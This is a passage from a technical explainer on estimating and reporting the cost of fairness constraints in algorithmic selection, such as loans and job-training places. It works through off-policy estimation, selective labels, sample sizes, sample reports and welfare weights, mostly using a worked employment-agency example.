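The listed settings also seem to contain a misprint. The lender gains 2 from a repaid loan and loses 2 from a default, while the borrower's score rises by 2 or falls by 14. At those values, a loan raises the expected score only of people whose chance of repaying is above 87.5%. The investment policy would then lend to hardly anyone in group B, and the gap could not have narrowed as reported. The paper's high-risk version is supposed to have a larger score penalty, but the listed fall is only 10.

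Jabbari and Wang used real data, the credit scores of white and Black Americans, only in the one-round experiments. In those experiments, the price reached zero only when the limit on the gap was looser than the one needed in the simulated data, where the groups averaged 80 and 60. The claim that the price fades over time has therefore not been tested on data from real people.

### What comes back to the lender

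Valdrighi and colleagues consider just two rounds: the lender applies a policy, people's scores change, and the lender applies the same policy again. They compare policies by the lender's loss and by fairness in the second round.

Suppose a bank earns €100 on a repaid loan and loses €500 on a default, so it breaks even at an 83.3% chance of repayment. A loan to someone exactly at that point costs nothing on average. If repaying raises the person's chance of repaying the next loan by ten percentage points, that second loan has an expected profit of €60. There is a one-in-six chance that the person defaults on the first loan and doesn't get a second, so the expected later gain is €50. In general,

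later gain = loss on a default × (chance of repaying after one repayment − break-even chance)

Whenever this is positive for the disadvantaged group, accepting some of its members just below the break-even point lowers the bank's second-round loss. A small positive weight on fairness has this effect if fairness means helping the worst-off group, here by lowering the higher of the two groups' rejection rates. The bank then never has to reject more people from either group.

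If fairness means equalising the groups, the bank may also reject more people from the advantaged group, some of whom would have become better customers. Its later loss falls only if it gains more from the disadvantaged group than it loses from the advantaged one. The disadvantaged group could also overtake the advantaged one, which would reopen the gap in the opposite direction.

The researchers used US credit data to simulate 500,000 applicants, 88% white and 12% Black, with scores from 300 to 850. A default cost the lender five times what a repaid loan earned and lowered the borrower's score by 150 points. With no weight on fairness, the cut-off for Black applicants was about 655. The table shows the results of raising the worst-off group. For every weight below the one shown, some fairer policy did at least as well on both counts in the second round and better on at least one.

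| Points gained by repaying | Fairness weight | Cut-off for Black applicants at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | 550 |

The cut-off for white applicants stayed the same. When the policy equalised the groups instead, with 75 points for repaying, the cut-off for white applicants rose from about 600 to as much as 700. In that case, the lender's second-round loss was lowest with no weight on fairness.

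These weights do not maximise profit over both rounds, because the comparison leaves out the first round. In the €100 and €500 example, a first loan to someone with a 75% chance of repaying loses €50 on average. If repaying raises that chance to 85%, the expected gain from a second loan is €7.50. The applicant looks worth accepting if only the second round is counted, but the bank loses €42.50 on average over the two rounds, which only later loans could recover.

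Measuring the lender's results by accuracy can be even more misleading. In another simulation, defaulting lowered applicants' scores, but repaying did not raise them. Putting more weight on fairness improved second-round accuracy because newly accepted Black applicants defaulted, their scores fell, and the lender could then reject them correctly. The lender's results did not improve when measured by the gains and losses on loans.

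### Testing the assumed changes

In these models, someone who repays and gains 75 points becomes as likely to repay as people who already had the higher score. But repaying might only show that the person was already reliable. The bank can profit from that information either way, but the loan has improved the borrower's prospects only if it made them more likely to repay later loans.

The models also don't allow rejected applicants' scores to improve. Liu and colleagues hold them constant, and Valdrighi and colleagues let them stay the same or fall. If rejected people tend to recover on their own, accepting them adds less than the models suggest.

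People and employers may also change their behaviour. *The Role of Referrals in Immobility, Inequality, and Inefficiency in Labor Markets* (2020) models a job market where workers find jobs through contacts. In the model, one round of affirmative action lowers output at first because employers pass over some referred candidates. It then raises output in every later period because more people in the disadvantaged group have jobs and can refer others. The paper contrasts this with Coate and Loury (1993), who showed that a long-term policy can make a group depend on it and invest less in skills.

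*Impact of Fairness Regulations on Institutions' Policies and Population Qualifications* (2024) proves that if selection improves people's qualifications on average, an institution's income minus its fairness penalty never falls from one round to the next. This also holds when there is no penalty, so a steady rise in results would not show that fairness costs nothing. Finding the price still requires comparing the institution's results over time with and without the penalty.

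To test the assumptions, an organisation needs to follow up both the people it selects and those it rejects. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) builds its method on a measure of delayed impact for each person, such as a borrower's later financial position. The agency could record employment and earnings two years after each intake.

Tied scores would let the agency fairly compare people who get training with people who don't. Under equal selection rates, 60 of the 90 people in group A who score 0.6 get a place, as do 30 of the 100 people in group B who score 0.4. If the agency chose them by lottery, comparing winners with losers in each group would show the later benefit of training and whether it is €200 larger in group B. If later benefits varied between people with a standard deviation of €1,000, the estimated difference between the groups would have a standard error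 of about €310 after one intake and about €100 after ten.

These lotteries lose no value, because everyone in each one has the same score. *The Accuracy Trap* (Moon, Tamura and Guha, 2026) suggests wider lotteries as a way to reduce relative inequality when places are scarce, but these can be expensive. If the agency drew its 200 trainees at random from everyone scoring 0.4 or more, it would reach 104 people in need instead of 134 and lose €30,000.

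## Estimating the price from data

The employment agency's €6,000 price for equal selection rates was calculated from every applicant's true probability of need. A real agency has only its scores and its records of past intakes, which show what happened under the policy it used at the time. To estimate the price, it has to work out what two policies would have achieved, at least one of which it has never used.

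### Outcomes that nobody recorded

A bank never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid, and a court never learns whether the defendants it detained would have committed a crime before trial. The agency, by contrast, observes need only among the people it rejected, because it can't find out whether someone it trained would have stayed out of work without help. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) relates it to verification bias in medicine, where estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong because doctors establish the true diagnosis only for some patients.

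A common remedy is to predict the missing outcomes from the recorded ones. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes two versions. One fills in only the unknown outcomes, and the other also replaces the known outcomes with predictions. Both work only if selected and rejected people with the same recorded characteristics would have the same outcomes on average.

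Suppose 100 loan applicants have identical records. A loan officer who met them in person lent to 60, and 54 of those repaid. If the other 40 would have repaid at the same 90% rate, lending to everyone would have brought 90 repayments. But the officer may have turned people away for reasons not in the file. Without any assumption about the 40, the total could be from 54 to 94. If the bank assumes that between 60% and 90% of them would have repaid, the range narrows to 78 to 90. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops bounds for cases like this, where past decision-makers had information that is missing from the data.

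Such bounds are often too wide to measure a price of a few per cent, but they can still be used to answer some questions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) tests whether a policy could be on the frontier between accuracy and equal selection rates, without assuming anything about why outcomes are missing. The test fills in each missing outcome in the way most favourable to the current policy, so every decision that can't be checked counts as correct. If another policy still makes fewer mistakes in both groups, with no wider gap in selection rates, the current policy is off the frontier whatever the missing outcomes were. The method can also construct a single alternative that is better in every case.

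This method measures accuracy, so it can show that a policy is wasteful but can't estimate the price of fairness. It also needs some recorded outcomes of both kinds for every type of person. Liu, Molinari and Velez estimate the frontier itself, with a confidence region, under stronger assumptions. They assume that outcomes are missing at random among people with the same recorded characteristics, and that every type of person had a real chance of having their outcome recorded.

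### Need and benefit

The agency's figures assume that training is worth €1,000 for anyone in need, but the people most at risk are not always the ones a course helps most.

Suppose training lowers the risk of long-term unemployment from 60% to 40% for people in group A who score 0.6, and from 40% to 15% for people in group B who score 0.4. If need is measured by the risk without training, moving one training place from A to B reaches 0.2 fewer people in need on average. But the move also prevents 0.05 more cases of long-term unemployment on average, so a price of fairness calculated from need would have the wrong sign.

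*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses valuing final outcomes separately from the decisions themselves. For bail, the first value would be the harm of a missed court date or a new crime, and the second would be the cost of detention to society. Estimating the benefit of help also requires comparing similar people who did and did not get it, because nobody's record shows both outcomes. The Swiss study of job programmes used such comparisons to estimate how many months each person would work under each programme.

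The fairness gap can also depend on how much each group benefits. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Double Fairness Policy Learning* that a training programme can admit two groups equally and still help one less, for instance because its members lack transport or have children to look after. In the training data they analysed, one group's probability of securing an internship was nearly 20% lower than another's. Their method separates the outcome the organisation maximises, such as an insurer's revenue, from the outcome used to judge fairness, such as customers' welfare. An organisation controls only its own decisions, so it may have no policy that makes the second outcome equal across groups.

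### Three ways to value an untried policy

*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) compares three estimators. The direct method fits a model of outcomes, then averages its predictions for the decisions the new policy would make. Inverse propensity scoring, also called inverse-probability weighting, uses only the past cases in which the old policy made the decision the new one would make. It weights each case by one over the old policy's probability of making that decision, so if the old policy trained one in five similar people, each trained person counts as five.

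The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's predictions and corrects them wherever there are data:

value ≈ average of [m + match × (y − m) / p]

Here m is the model's predicted outcome for a person under the new policy's decision, y is the recorded outcome, and p is the probability that the old policy would make that same decision. The match term is 1 if the old policy made that decision and 0 otherwise.

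Suppose a lottery gave each of 100 past applicants with similar records a 20% chance of a training place. It happened to select 25 of them, and 15 of those found work after training. The agency wants to know how many would have found work if it had trained all 100. The true answer is 60, but the agency's model predicts 50.

- The direct method gives 50.
- Inverse propensity scoring gives 15 / 0.2 = 75, which is too high because the lottery drew 25 people instead of the expected 20.
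- The doubly robust estimate is 50 + (15 − 12.5) / 0.2 = 62.5.

Now suppose the model correctly predicts 60, but the agency has wrongly recorded the chance of a place as 40%. Inverse propensity scoring gives 37.5, while the doubly robust estimate is 60. With only one type of applicant, the agency could estimate the result directly from the 15 of 25 trainees who found work. The formula is useful when applicants differ in both their characteristics and their chance of selection.

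Dudík and colleagues show that the bias of the doubly robust estimate is the average product of two errors, one in the model and one in the probabilities. Suppose the true rate is 60%, the model predicts 70%, and the agency records a probability of 0.20 when the true probability was 0.18. On average, the direct method is then off by ten percentage points, inverse propensity scoring by six, and the doubly robust estimate by one.

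| Method | What must be right | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The outcome model, including for people the old policy seldom treated this way | Bias where data are thin |
| Inverse propensity | The old policy's probabilities | Large random error when probabilities are small |
| Doubly robust | Either of the two | Bias when both are wrong |

Dudík and colleagues tested the methods on nine public datasets with complete outcomes. They hid all but one randomly chosen outcome per case and compared the estimates with the true values. The direct method had by far the largest bias. The other two were unbiased, and the doubly robust estimate was the more precise. The test favoured these two methods because the researchers knew the probabilities exactly. For organisations that have to estimate the probabilities, *Doubly-Robust Off-Policy Evaluation with Estimated Logging Policy* (2024) proves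 that its doubly robust estimate still approaches the true value as data grow, if at least one of its two models has the right form.

None of the three methods can correct for unrecorded reasons behind past decisions. If caseworkers gave places to applicants who seemed motivated but did not record that impression, all three will usually count some of the effect of motivation as an effect of the course.

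Weighting also needs overlap: the old policy must sometimes have made the decision that the new policy would make. The agency's best policy never trains anyone who scores 0.4, so its records don't show how such people fare after training, and the agency could only estimate this by extrapolating from a model. It could create overlap by reassigning 10 places from people who score 0.6 to people chosen by lottery from the 250 who score 0.4. That would cost €2,000 in expected value per intake, and the estimates would improve slowly because each person chosen would represent 25 people.

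### Both policies on the same cases

A sound test follows the order of events in real use. The agency fits its model and sets both policies' thresholds on earlier intakes, then freezes them. It applies both policies to a later intake whose outcomes it did not use to fit the model or set the thresholds. It reports the difference in value between the two policies and the fairness gap under each, all with uncertainty intervals.

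Applying both policies to the same people gives a much more precise estimate of the difference between them. Suppose the test intake dates from before the course existed, so the agency knows who turned out to be in need. The best policy and the policy with equal selection rates have 170 selected people in common. They differ only in the 30 people from group A who lose a place and the 30 from group B who gain one. The outcomes of the shared 170 affect both totals equally, so they cancel out of the difference.

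If chance affects only who turns out to be in need, the variance of the number reached is 42.4 for each policy. If the agency tested the policies on two separate intakes, the variance of the difference would be 84.8 and its standard error 9.2 people. The 95% interval around the true loss of six people would run from −12 to 24. If the agency tested both policies on the same intake, only the 60 people who change places would affect the difference. Its variance would be 60 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 14.4 and its standard error 3.8, so the interval would run from −1.4 to 13.4. Separate intakes would need about six times as many applicants to estimate the loss as precisely.

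The same method works with incomplete outcomes. The agency calculates the doubly robust term for each person under each policy and subtracts one from the other. The difference is zero for anyone both policies treat the same way, and the spread of the differences gives the standard error.

Even so, one intake of 1,000 is not enough to show that the €6,000 loss exists, because the interval in euros runs from a gain of €1,400 to a loss of €13,400. Averaging ten similar intakes would narrow it to a loss of about €3,600 to €8,400.

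The fairness gap is also uncertain. The agency knows its selection rates exactly but must estimate recall from outcomes. If it adopts the policy that equalises recall, the measured recall gap in a single intake could easily be nine percentage points in either direction. Most of that uncertainty comes from group B, which has only about 97 people in need. If group B were a quarter of its current size, the margin would exceed 15 points.

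### Testing a loss against a margin

To show that a loss is small, the agency has to set a margin in advance and then try to reject the hypothesis that the true loss is at least that much. At the 5% level, it succeeds if

estimated loss + 1.645 × standard error < margin

Suppose the margin is €10,000 per intake and the estimated loss is €6,000. With one intake, the left side is about €12,200, so the agency cannot conclude that the loss is below its margin. With ten intakes, the left side falls to about €8,000, and the agency can draw that conclusion. If the true loss is €6,000, the agency needs six intakes for an 80% chance of passing the test.

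A similar test applies to fairness. To claim that the recall gap is within five points, the agency needs a 90% interval that lies entirely between −5 and 5. With data from one intake, the interval extends more than seven points on either side of the estimate, so the agency could not make the claim even if the measured gap were zero.

A tighter margin requires much more data. If the agency lowered its margin from €10,000 to €8,000, it would halve the distance between the margin and the true loss, and it would need 23 intakes instead of six. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Cost of Fairness in Service Policy Selection*, prove a similar rule for choosing among policies. They consider an organisation that uses simulations or pilots to compare a fixed list of policies and accepts only those whose fairness gap is within a tolerance κ. They distinguish the operational cost,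 which is the ordinary price of fairness, from the implementation cost, which is the number of samples the organisation needs to identify the best fair policy with a given reliability, such as 95%.

At some critical tolerance, κ₀, the identity of the best fair policy changes. For tolerances close to it,

samples needed ≈ log(1/δ) / [C × (κ − κ₀)²]

where δ is the acceptable chance of picking the wrong policy and C depends on how precisely the organisation can measure the gap. Halving the distance to κ₀ quadruples the samples. The price of fairness can stay the same throughout, because the same policy remains the best fair one.

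The choice of metric matters for the same reason. Suppose waiting times in two groups have the same distribution except that one group waits five minutes longer. The gap is then five minutes whether a hospital compares the mean waits, the 90th percentiles (the wait that only 10% of patients exceed), or the means of the longest 10% of waits. All three metrics rule out the same policies and have the same price, but extreme waits are harder to measure. If waiting times are normally distributed, the paper's formula implies that verifying the 90th percentile takes about 2.9 times as many samples as verifying the mean. In a simulation with a longer tail of extreme waits, equalising the mean of the longest 10% took more than three times the budget of equalising the overall mean.

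Liu, Hu and colleagues also simulated an emergency department with 12 possible rules for priority and fast-track treatment. They set the tolerances so that the same rule was best under all three metrics, at the same price. With 5,000 simulated samples, their method could find that rule at least 85% of the time when the metric was average waiting time, but not with either of the other two. The method concentrates samples on the closest comparisons, and it generally did better than spreading them evenly.

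These results come from simulated systems, in which a researcher can run any policy as often as the budget allows. An organisation that has only records of its old policy can't see what outcomes other decisions would have produced, so it would probably need more evidence than these results suggest.

### Tuning and testing on the same data

Using the same data to choose a policy and estimate its price makes the policy look better than it is. Suppose the agency tries 20 fairness-adjusted policies that each actually lose €6,000, and measures each loss with a standard error of €3,800. If the errors were independent, the best-looking policy would on average appear to *gain* about €1,100. The errors of similar policies are correlated, so the real distortion would be smaller, but it would still favour whichever policy the agency chose. If the agency instead picked its baseline from many candidates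 the same way, the price would look too high. The frontier in the credit benchmark has the same weakness, because the researchers derived it from their test data.

Measuring the fairness gap on the same data used to set the thresholds also understates it. Thresholds chosen to equalise recall on those data leave no gap there, but the gap reappears on new people.

### Small samples and who bears the errors

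Fallah and colleagues, who studied the lender that had to use one model for two groups, also examine how limited data affect the frontier. In their setup, a planner chooses how much weight to give each group's prediction error, then fits a single linear formula for everyone. They define fairness as equal average squared error in the two groups.

The paper's main finding is that a small overall loss can hide a large shift between groups. Suppose a single characteristic has the same spread in both groups, and its ideal coefficient is 1 for group A and 0 for group B. A planner who weights the groups equally would choose 0.5, which adds 0.25 to each group's squared error. If limited data lead the planner to estimate 0.6 instead, the added error becomes 0.16 for group A and 0.36 for group B. The average rises only from 0.25 to 0.26, but the groups' added errors now differ by 0.20.

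Near the planner's best choice, one group's gains and the other's losses almost cancel in the weighted total, even though neither is small for the group itself. An organisation that checks only the total could therefore conclude that its sample was large enough when it had adopted a different trade-off from the one it intended. In simulations, the fitted models tended to be closer to the middle of the frontier than the planner intended.

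Fallah and colleagues also work out how to divide a data-collection budget between groups. If the planner already knows how characteristics are distributed in each group, more of the data should come from the group with the greater weight, noisier outcomes or more varied characteristics. If the planner must learn those distributions from the same sample, and the groups differ greatly in how characteristics predict the outcome, the sample should be closer to an even split. They also prove a bound on the estimation error that holds at every point on the frontier simultaneously and shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of each group's sample size. The guarantee therefore still holds if the planner chooses a point after seeing the fitted frontier.

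All of their experiments used artificial data and measured prediction error, not the value of decisions. The arithmetic of the shift applies generally, but the size of the shift in a real programme is still unknown.

### Gaps that vanish only in the predictions

An agency could calculate the price from its scores, as the running example does, instead of waiting for outcomes. This works only if the scores are calibrated in each group. If half of the people in group B who score 0.4 are in need, the 30 swaps lose three people in need instead of six, and the price is €3,000. If only 30% are in need, the price is €9,000.

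Poor predictions can distort the fairness gap in the same way. *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (Osei, 2026) divided a limited budget among people to maximise total predicted benefit, while requiring two groups to have the same average predicted benefit. It then checked whether the groups' true average benefits were also equal.

The main test used 2018 US Census data on Black and white people in California and Texas, with income as a proxy for benefit. A model predicted income without using race, and the budget covered 30% of people. The table shows averages over ten random splits of the data.

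| True gap in benefit per person | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | $19,112 | $16,357 |
| Equal predicted benefit | $6,577 | $5,846 |
| Share of the gap that remained | 34.4% | 35.7% |

Judged by the predictions, the requirement had closed the gap completely. In the true incomes, about a third of it was still there.

In a companion test on artificial data, Osei created predictions by adding random noise to the true outcomes. The true gap grew with the noise and then levelled off. Increasing the population from 500 to 8,000 made the gap less variable but hardly changed its average size. Osei concludes that more data do not correct the problem. But the test added more people with equally noisy predictions, so it does not rule out that training a model on more or better data would help.

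Recalibrating the predictions for each group should remove much of the remaining gap, which is likely caused by miscalibration within groups. When predictions are noisy, people with very high predicted benefits owe them partly to luck, and their true outcomes fall back towards their group's average, which is lower in the disadvantaged group. In the Census data, a model that ignores race probably also overestimates the incomes of Black people relative to those of white people with similar characteristics.

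Osei studied only equal average benefit, but this error can also affect equal recall, which depends on who turns out to be in need. It does not affect equal selection rates, because an organisation can count whom it selects without predicting anything.

### Drift over time

A frozen policy can also go out of date. If need rises in every group, a fixed score cut-off will select more people than the agency has places for. It is safer to freeze the number of places for each group and fill them from the top of that group's list.

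The price can also change over time. Suppose a large local employer closes, and 55% of the people in group B who score 0.4 are now in need. Each swap then reaches 0.05 fewer people in need on average, instead of 0.2 fewer, and equalising selection rates costs €1,500 instead of €6,000. An estimate from the previous year would be four times the new price.

The agency should therefore test several intakes in chronological order and report each result. It should base the interval on how much the loss varies between intakes, because that variation includes drift as well as chance. If the ten yearly losses had a standard deviation of €6,000 instead of the €3,800 expected from chance alone, the standard error of their average would be €1,900 instead of €1,200. The upper limit in the margin test would rise from about €8,000 to about €9,100, much closer to the agency's €10,000 margin.

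## How to report the cost beside the fairness gain

Suppose the employment agency estimates from its tests that equal selection rates cost it €6,000 per intake. It could truthfully report this as a loss of 4.5%, 7.9% or 11.1%, and few readers would work out how these figures are related. According to *Effectiveness, efficiency, and equity tradeoffs in public programs* (2023), people generally judge public programmes intuitively, without complex calculations, and how an organisation presents its results is likely to affect how well they can judge.

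### One loss, several percentages

Each percentage divides the same €6,000 by a different total.

| Total | Amount | Loss as a share | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross benefit | €134,000 | 4.5% | Fall in the number of people in need reached |
| Gain over random selection | €76,200 | 7.9% | Part of the benefit of using scores that disappears |
| Net benefit | €54,000 | 11.1% | Part of the programme's surplus over its costs that disappears |

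The loss is easiest to interpret as a share of gross benefit, because the agency reaches 4.5% fewer people in need whatever a place costs. The loss as a share of net benefit depends heavily on costs. If a place cost €500 instead of €400, the agency would select the same people and still lose €6,000, but its net benefit would be only €34,000, so the loss would be 17.6% of net benefit.

Giving out the 200 places at random would reach 57.8 people in need on average. Ranking applicants by score reaches 76.2 more. Requiring equal selection rates reduces that gain by six, so ranking still keeps 92% of its advantage over a lottery. This figure matters to an agency that is deciding whether to rank applicants at all, because a lottery among all applicants would also select both groups at the same rate on average.

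A percentage alone doesn't show how large the loss is. Singh, Kanich and Kash (2026), in *Effect of Resources on the Efficiency-Fairness Tradeoff for Allocation Problems*, give an example in which an organisation has 100, 200 or 300 units of a resource. The amount at stake triples, but the price of fairness as a ratio stays the same. Likewise, an agency with ten times as many applicants and places would lose €60,000 rather than €6,000, but this would still be 11.1% of its net benefit. The amount alone isn't enough either, since €6,000 could be most of a small programme's value or a negligible share of a large one's. A report therefore needs to state the amount, the percentage and which total the percentage refers to.

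### A sample report

Readers also need to know what the baseline policy maximises and how many places it had. Otherwise, an agency that replaced a poor score while equalising selection rates could report a gain that came from the new score. The sample below assumes that the agency tested both policies on ten past intakes and that the average results matched the expected ones.

| | Baseline policy | Adjusted policy | Change |
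|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Highest value, at €1,000 per person in need reached minus €400 per place | The same, with equal selection rates | |
| Capacity | 200 places for 1,000 applicants | 200 places for 1,000 applicants | None |
| Selection rates, A and B | 25.0%, 12.5% | 20.0%, 20.0% | Gap closes by 12.5 points |
| Recall, A and B | 53.1%, 33.0% | 43.8%, 45.4% | Gap of 20.1 points becomes 1.6 in favour of B |
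| Value per intake, with 95% interval | €54,000 (€50,000 to €58,000) | €48,000 (€44,000 to €52,000) | −€6,000 (−€8,400 to −€3,600) |
| Loss as a share of net benefit | | | 11.1% |
| Cost per point of gap closed | | | €480 |
| People in need reached, group A | 102 | 84 | −18 |
| People in need reached, group B | 32 | 44 | +12 |

The report should always include the interval for the loss. The two policies mostly select the same people, so this interval is narrower than the intervals for the two values, and it excludes zero. The intervals for the two values overlap, so a reader who saw only those might conclude that the requirement doesn't reduce value.

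The €480 is an average, though here every point costs the same. With the finer scores used earlier, equal selection rates cost €2,400, an average of €192 per point, but the last point costs almost €400. An agency in that case should report both the average and the cost of the last point, since the latter is what it would save by stopping one point short of equality.

For the same reason, the report should include policies between the two extremes.

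| Swaps | Gap in selection rates (points) | Lower rate divided by higher rate | Gap in recall (points) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 0.50 | 20.1 | €54,000 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 0.64 | 12.9 | €52,000 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 0.81 | 5.6 | €50,000 |
| 30 | 0 | 1.00 | −1.6 | €48,000 |

The usual price of fairness compares only the first and last rows. Singh and colleagues note that it doesn't show a decision-maker which point on the frontier to choose.

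### How units change the trade-off

Singh and colleagues also show that the choice of units can determine whether extra resources seem to reduce or increase the loss from fairness. Their first example measures benefit as need met, and each unit of a resource meets twice as much need in group 1 as in group 2. The most efficient policy gives everything to group 1. Equal benefit requires giving two thirds of the resource to group 2, which lowers the total benefit by a third, so the loss grows in proportion to the resources.

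In the second example, benefit depends on outcomes, such as how quickly a city clears snow. A second snowplough halves the time a district waits, but a third cuts it by only a third. A group that receives r units gets a benefit of 1 − 1/(2r) if it is group 1 and 1 − 1/r if it is group 2. If the city can divide its resources freely, requiring equal benefit lowers the average benefit from 0.271 to 0.250 when there are two units in total, a loss of 8%. With ten units, the average falls only from 0.854 to 0.850, or 0.5%. A city applying for more money could therefore predict that the money will increase the conflict with fairness or nearly eliminate it, depending on what the city counts as benefit.

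Neither unit is always right. A city might value police officers because their presence makes people feel safe or because they prevent crime. The employment agency counts people in need who get a place, but it could count months of work gained instead. Earlier examples showed that changing the unit in this way can reverse the sign of the price.

The size of the fairness gap also depends on how it is measured. Suppose new street sweepers cut the time between cleanings from two days to six hours in one district, and from one day to three hours in another. The difference falls from 24 hours to three, but the first district still waits twice as long, so fairness has not improved by the ratio of waiting times. If the measure is clean days in a 30-day month, the districts were almost equal from the start, at 28 and 29.

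Singh and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation based on more than 18,000 food inspections in Chicago. They compared a fairer schedule with one designed to find serious violations early, with between two and 35 inspectors. The cost to each of nine regions was the average number of days before an inspector reached restaurants with serious violations. With more inspectors, the two schedules became more alike in average delay and in the absolute differences between regions, but the difference in fairness between the schedules hardly changed when measured by ratios of delays.

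They advise against combining costs with ratios when resources can change. Absolute differences give the same answer for benefits and costs, though ratios can be easier to interpret. For example, the agency's recall gap is 20.1 points whether the agency counts the people in need it reaches or those it misses, but the ratio between the groups is 0.62 for people reached and 0.70 for people missed. If the agency publishes the rate for each group, as in the sample report, readers can calculate either measure.

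### Fixed limits

The simplest way to choose a point on the frontier is to set a maximum fairness gap and accept the price of meeting it. If the agency allows a gap of five points in selection rates, it needs 18 swaps and loses €3,600. If it applies the four-fifths rule, it needs 20 swaps and loses €4,000. People can check whether the agency has complied without agreeing on the value of reaching someone in need.

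This rule ignores how much value the agency gives up for each point. The agency would stop at five points even if the next point required giving up almost no value, and would go that far even if each point required giving up ten times as much. Gans (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, adds that a limit on the gap in error rates can rule out models that make fewer errors in both groups. This can happen when the data are more informative about one group than the other, because the fairest model then equalizes error rates partly by making worse predictions.

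An organisation can instead set a limit on how much value it is willing to lose and find the smallest gap within that limit, as Tavory and colleagues did with insurance, credit and fraud data. This protects the budget, but the result depends on the denominator used to calculate the percentage loss. The table shows what the agency could do if it agreed to lose at most 5%.

| 5% of | Maximum loss | Swaps | Remaining gap in selection rates |
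|---|---|---|---|
| Net benefit | €2,700 | 13 | 7.1 points |
| Gain over random selection | €3,810 | 19 | 4.6 points |
| Gross benefit | €6,700 | 30 | 0 |

The same limit on lost value could allow full equality or less than half of it, depending on which total the loss is divided by. An organisation that sets such a limit should name the total before it sees the frontier, or it could choose whichever total gives the answer it wants.

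### Welfare weights

Neither kind of limit compares the fairness gained with the value lost. Welfare economics does this by giving more weight to benefits for some groups, and *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare* (2025) proposes social welfare as a guiding principle for machine learning in general. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, apply it to a programme with limited places. Their planner maximises

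∑ ψ_g × θ(g, w) × t(g, w) × P(g, w)

where the sum runs over every combination of group g and other characteristics w. P is the share of the population with that combination, t is their chance of selection, and θ is their average outcome if selected. The weight ψ_g is the importance of a benefit to someone in group g.

Because places are limited, the best policy selects people with the highest values of ψ_g × θ, so it sets a separate threshold for each group. The relative weights can be calculated from these thresholds. If an agency selects people in group A down to a probability of 0.56 and people in group B down to 0.40, it is treating a benefit in group B as worth 0.56 / 0.40 = 1.4 times as much as a benefit in group A. Stating this ratio can help people judge whether they agree with the policy.

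Rambachan and colleagues prove that a planner who makes the decisions herself should use the same prediction model whatever weights she chooses. Her concern for equality affects only how she uses the predictions. Gans argues that separating prediction from decision in this way makes value judgements easier to see, because an organisation must justify its thresholds openly and can't simply call its algorithm fair.

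Gans also concludes that weights lead to better results than fairness constraints. This is close to true by definition, because no policy can score higher on a welfare function than the policy that maximises it. But agreeing on the function is difficult. Rambachan and colleagues assume that people agree on which outcome matters, and cite the health-cost algorithm as a case where they did not. Group-specific thresholds may also be illegal.

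Fixed weights can produce extreme policies. Each of the agency's swaps replaces someone in group A who scores 0.6 with someone in group B who scores 0.4, so the agency should make no swaps if a benefit in group B counts for less than 1.5 times as much as one in group A. If it counts for slightly more than that, the agency should replace all 90 people in group A who score 0.6. It would then select 10% of group A and 35% of group B, which reverses the original gap and doubles its size.

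One solution is to give a group less extra weight as it catches up. Bertsimas and colleagues, who studied air traffic, use a family of welfare functions that add up

u^(1−α) / (1−α)

for each party, where u is the party's benefit and α measures aversion to inequality. One more unit of benefit then counts for u^(−α), so it matters more to a party that has little. When α is zero, only the total matters. When α is 1, the formula uses the logarithm of u.

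For the agency, let u be the number of people in need reached per group member, and weight each group by its size. The best policy makes no swaps until α is about 0.54. When α is 1, it is the size-weighted proportional fairness policy from earlier, with 20 swaps. When α is 2, it makes about 32 swaps. As α increases without limit, it approaches the max-min policy, which makes 45 swaps and reaches 12.5 people in need per 100 members of each group.

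Bertsimas and colleagues also define a price of efficiency, the amount the worst-off party loses when the planner pursues the highest total. The agency's highest-total policy reaches only 8 people in need per 100 members of group B, 36% fewer than the 12.5 it could guarantee to both groups. Reporting this loss beside the price of fairness partly answers the complaint that researchers count only the losses from being fair.

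### Asking people where to stop

Another solution is to put a price on the gap itself. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Fair*, did this for a hypothetical programme offering free rides to court. Missing a court date can lead to arrest, and some people miss theirs because they lack transport. The researchers used records of 22,283 cases from the public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, and assumed that rides cost $5 a mile. Vietnamese clients tend to live further from the courthouse, so a policy that maximised appearances with an $80,000 budget would spend an average of $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client.

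Their planner maximises

average value of decisions − ∑ λ_g × |average spending on group g − average spending overall|

within the budget. Unlike a fixed group weight, the penalty increases again if spending overshoots equality. The penalty weight λ_g means little to most readers by itself. In one simulation, value was the share of clients who appeared in court and λ was 0.004. A group whose spending was $1 away from the average therefore counted as much as a fall of 0.4 percentage points in appearances. With an average budget of $5 per person, one method of learning the policy spent $3.36 less than average on Vietnamese clients without the penalty and $2.21 less with it. A report should state the remaining gap as well as λ.

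Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest choosing λ by showing policymakers pairs of realistic outcomes and finding the value that best fits their choices. In an illustrative survey, they asked 136 Americans to divide rides between Black and white residents when Black residents lived further away. Most would accept more missed court dates to give Black residents more rides. Democrats and Republicans both gave Black residents about half the rides on average, but opinions within each party varied widely.

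Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues (2023) tested such choices in a larger survey, using real advertising costs. For *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation*, they worked with GetCalFresh, an online service that helps Californians apply for food assistance. In one experiment in San Diego, spending the whole daily budget on English advertisements would have brought in about 36 English speakers and 3 Spanish speakers. Spending it all on Spanish advertisements would have brought in 7 English speakers and 13 Spanish speakers.

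Spanish speakers make up 23% of adults living in poverty there. If applications change in proportion to spending, as the researchers assume, matching that share would reduce the daily total from 39 to about 31, a price of fairness of 20%. The survey expressed this loss as a number of people, not an amount of money.

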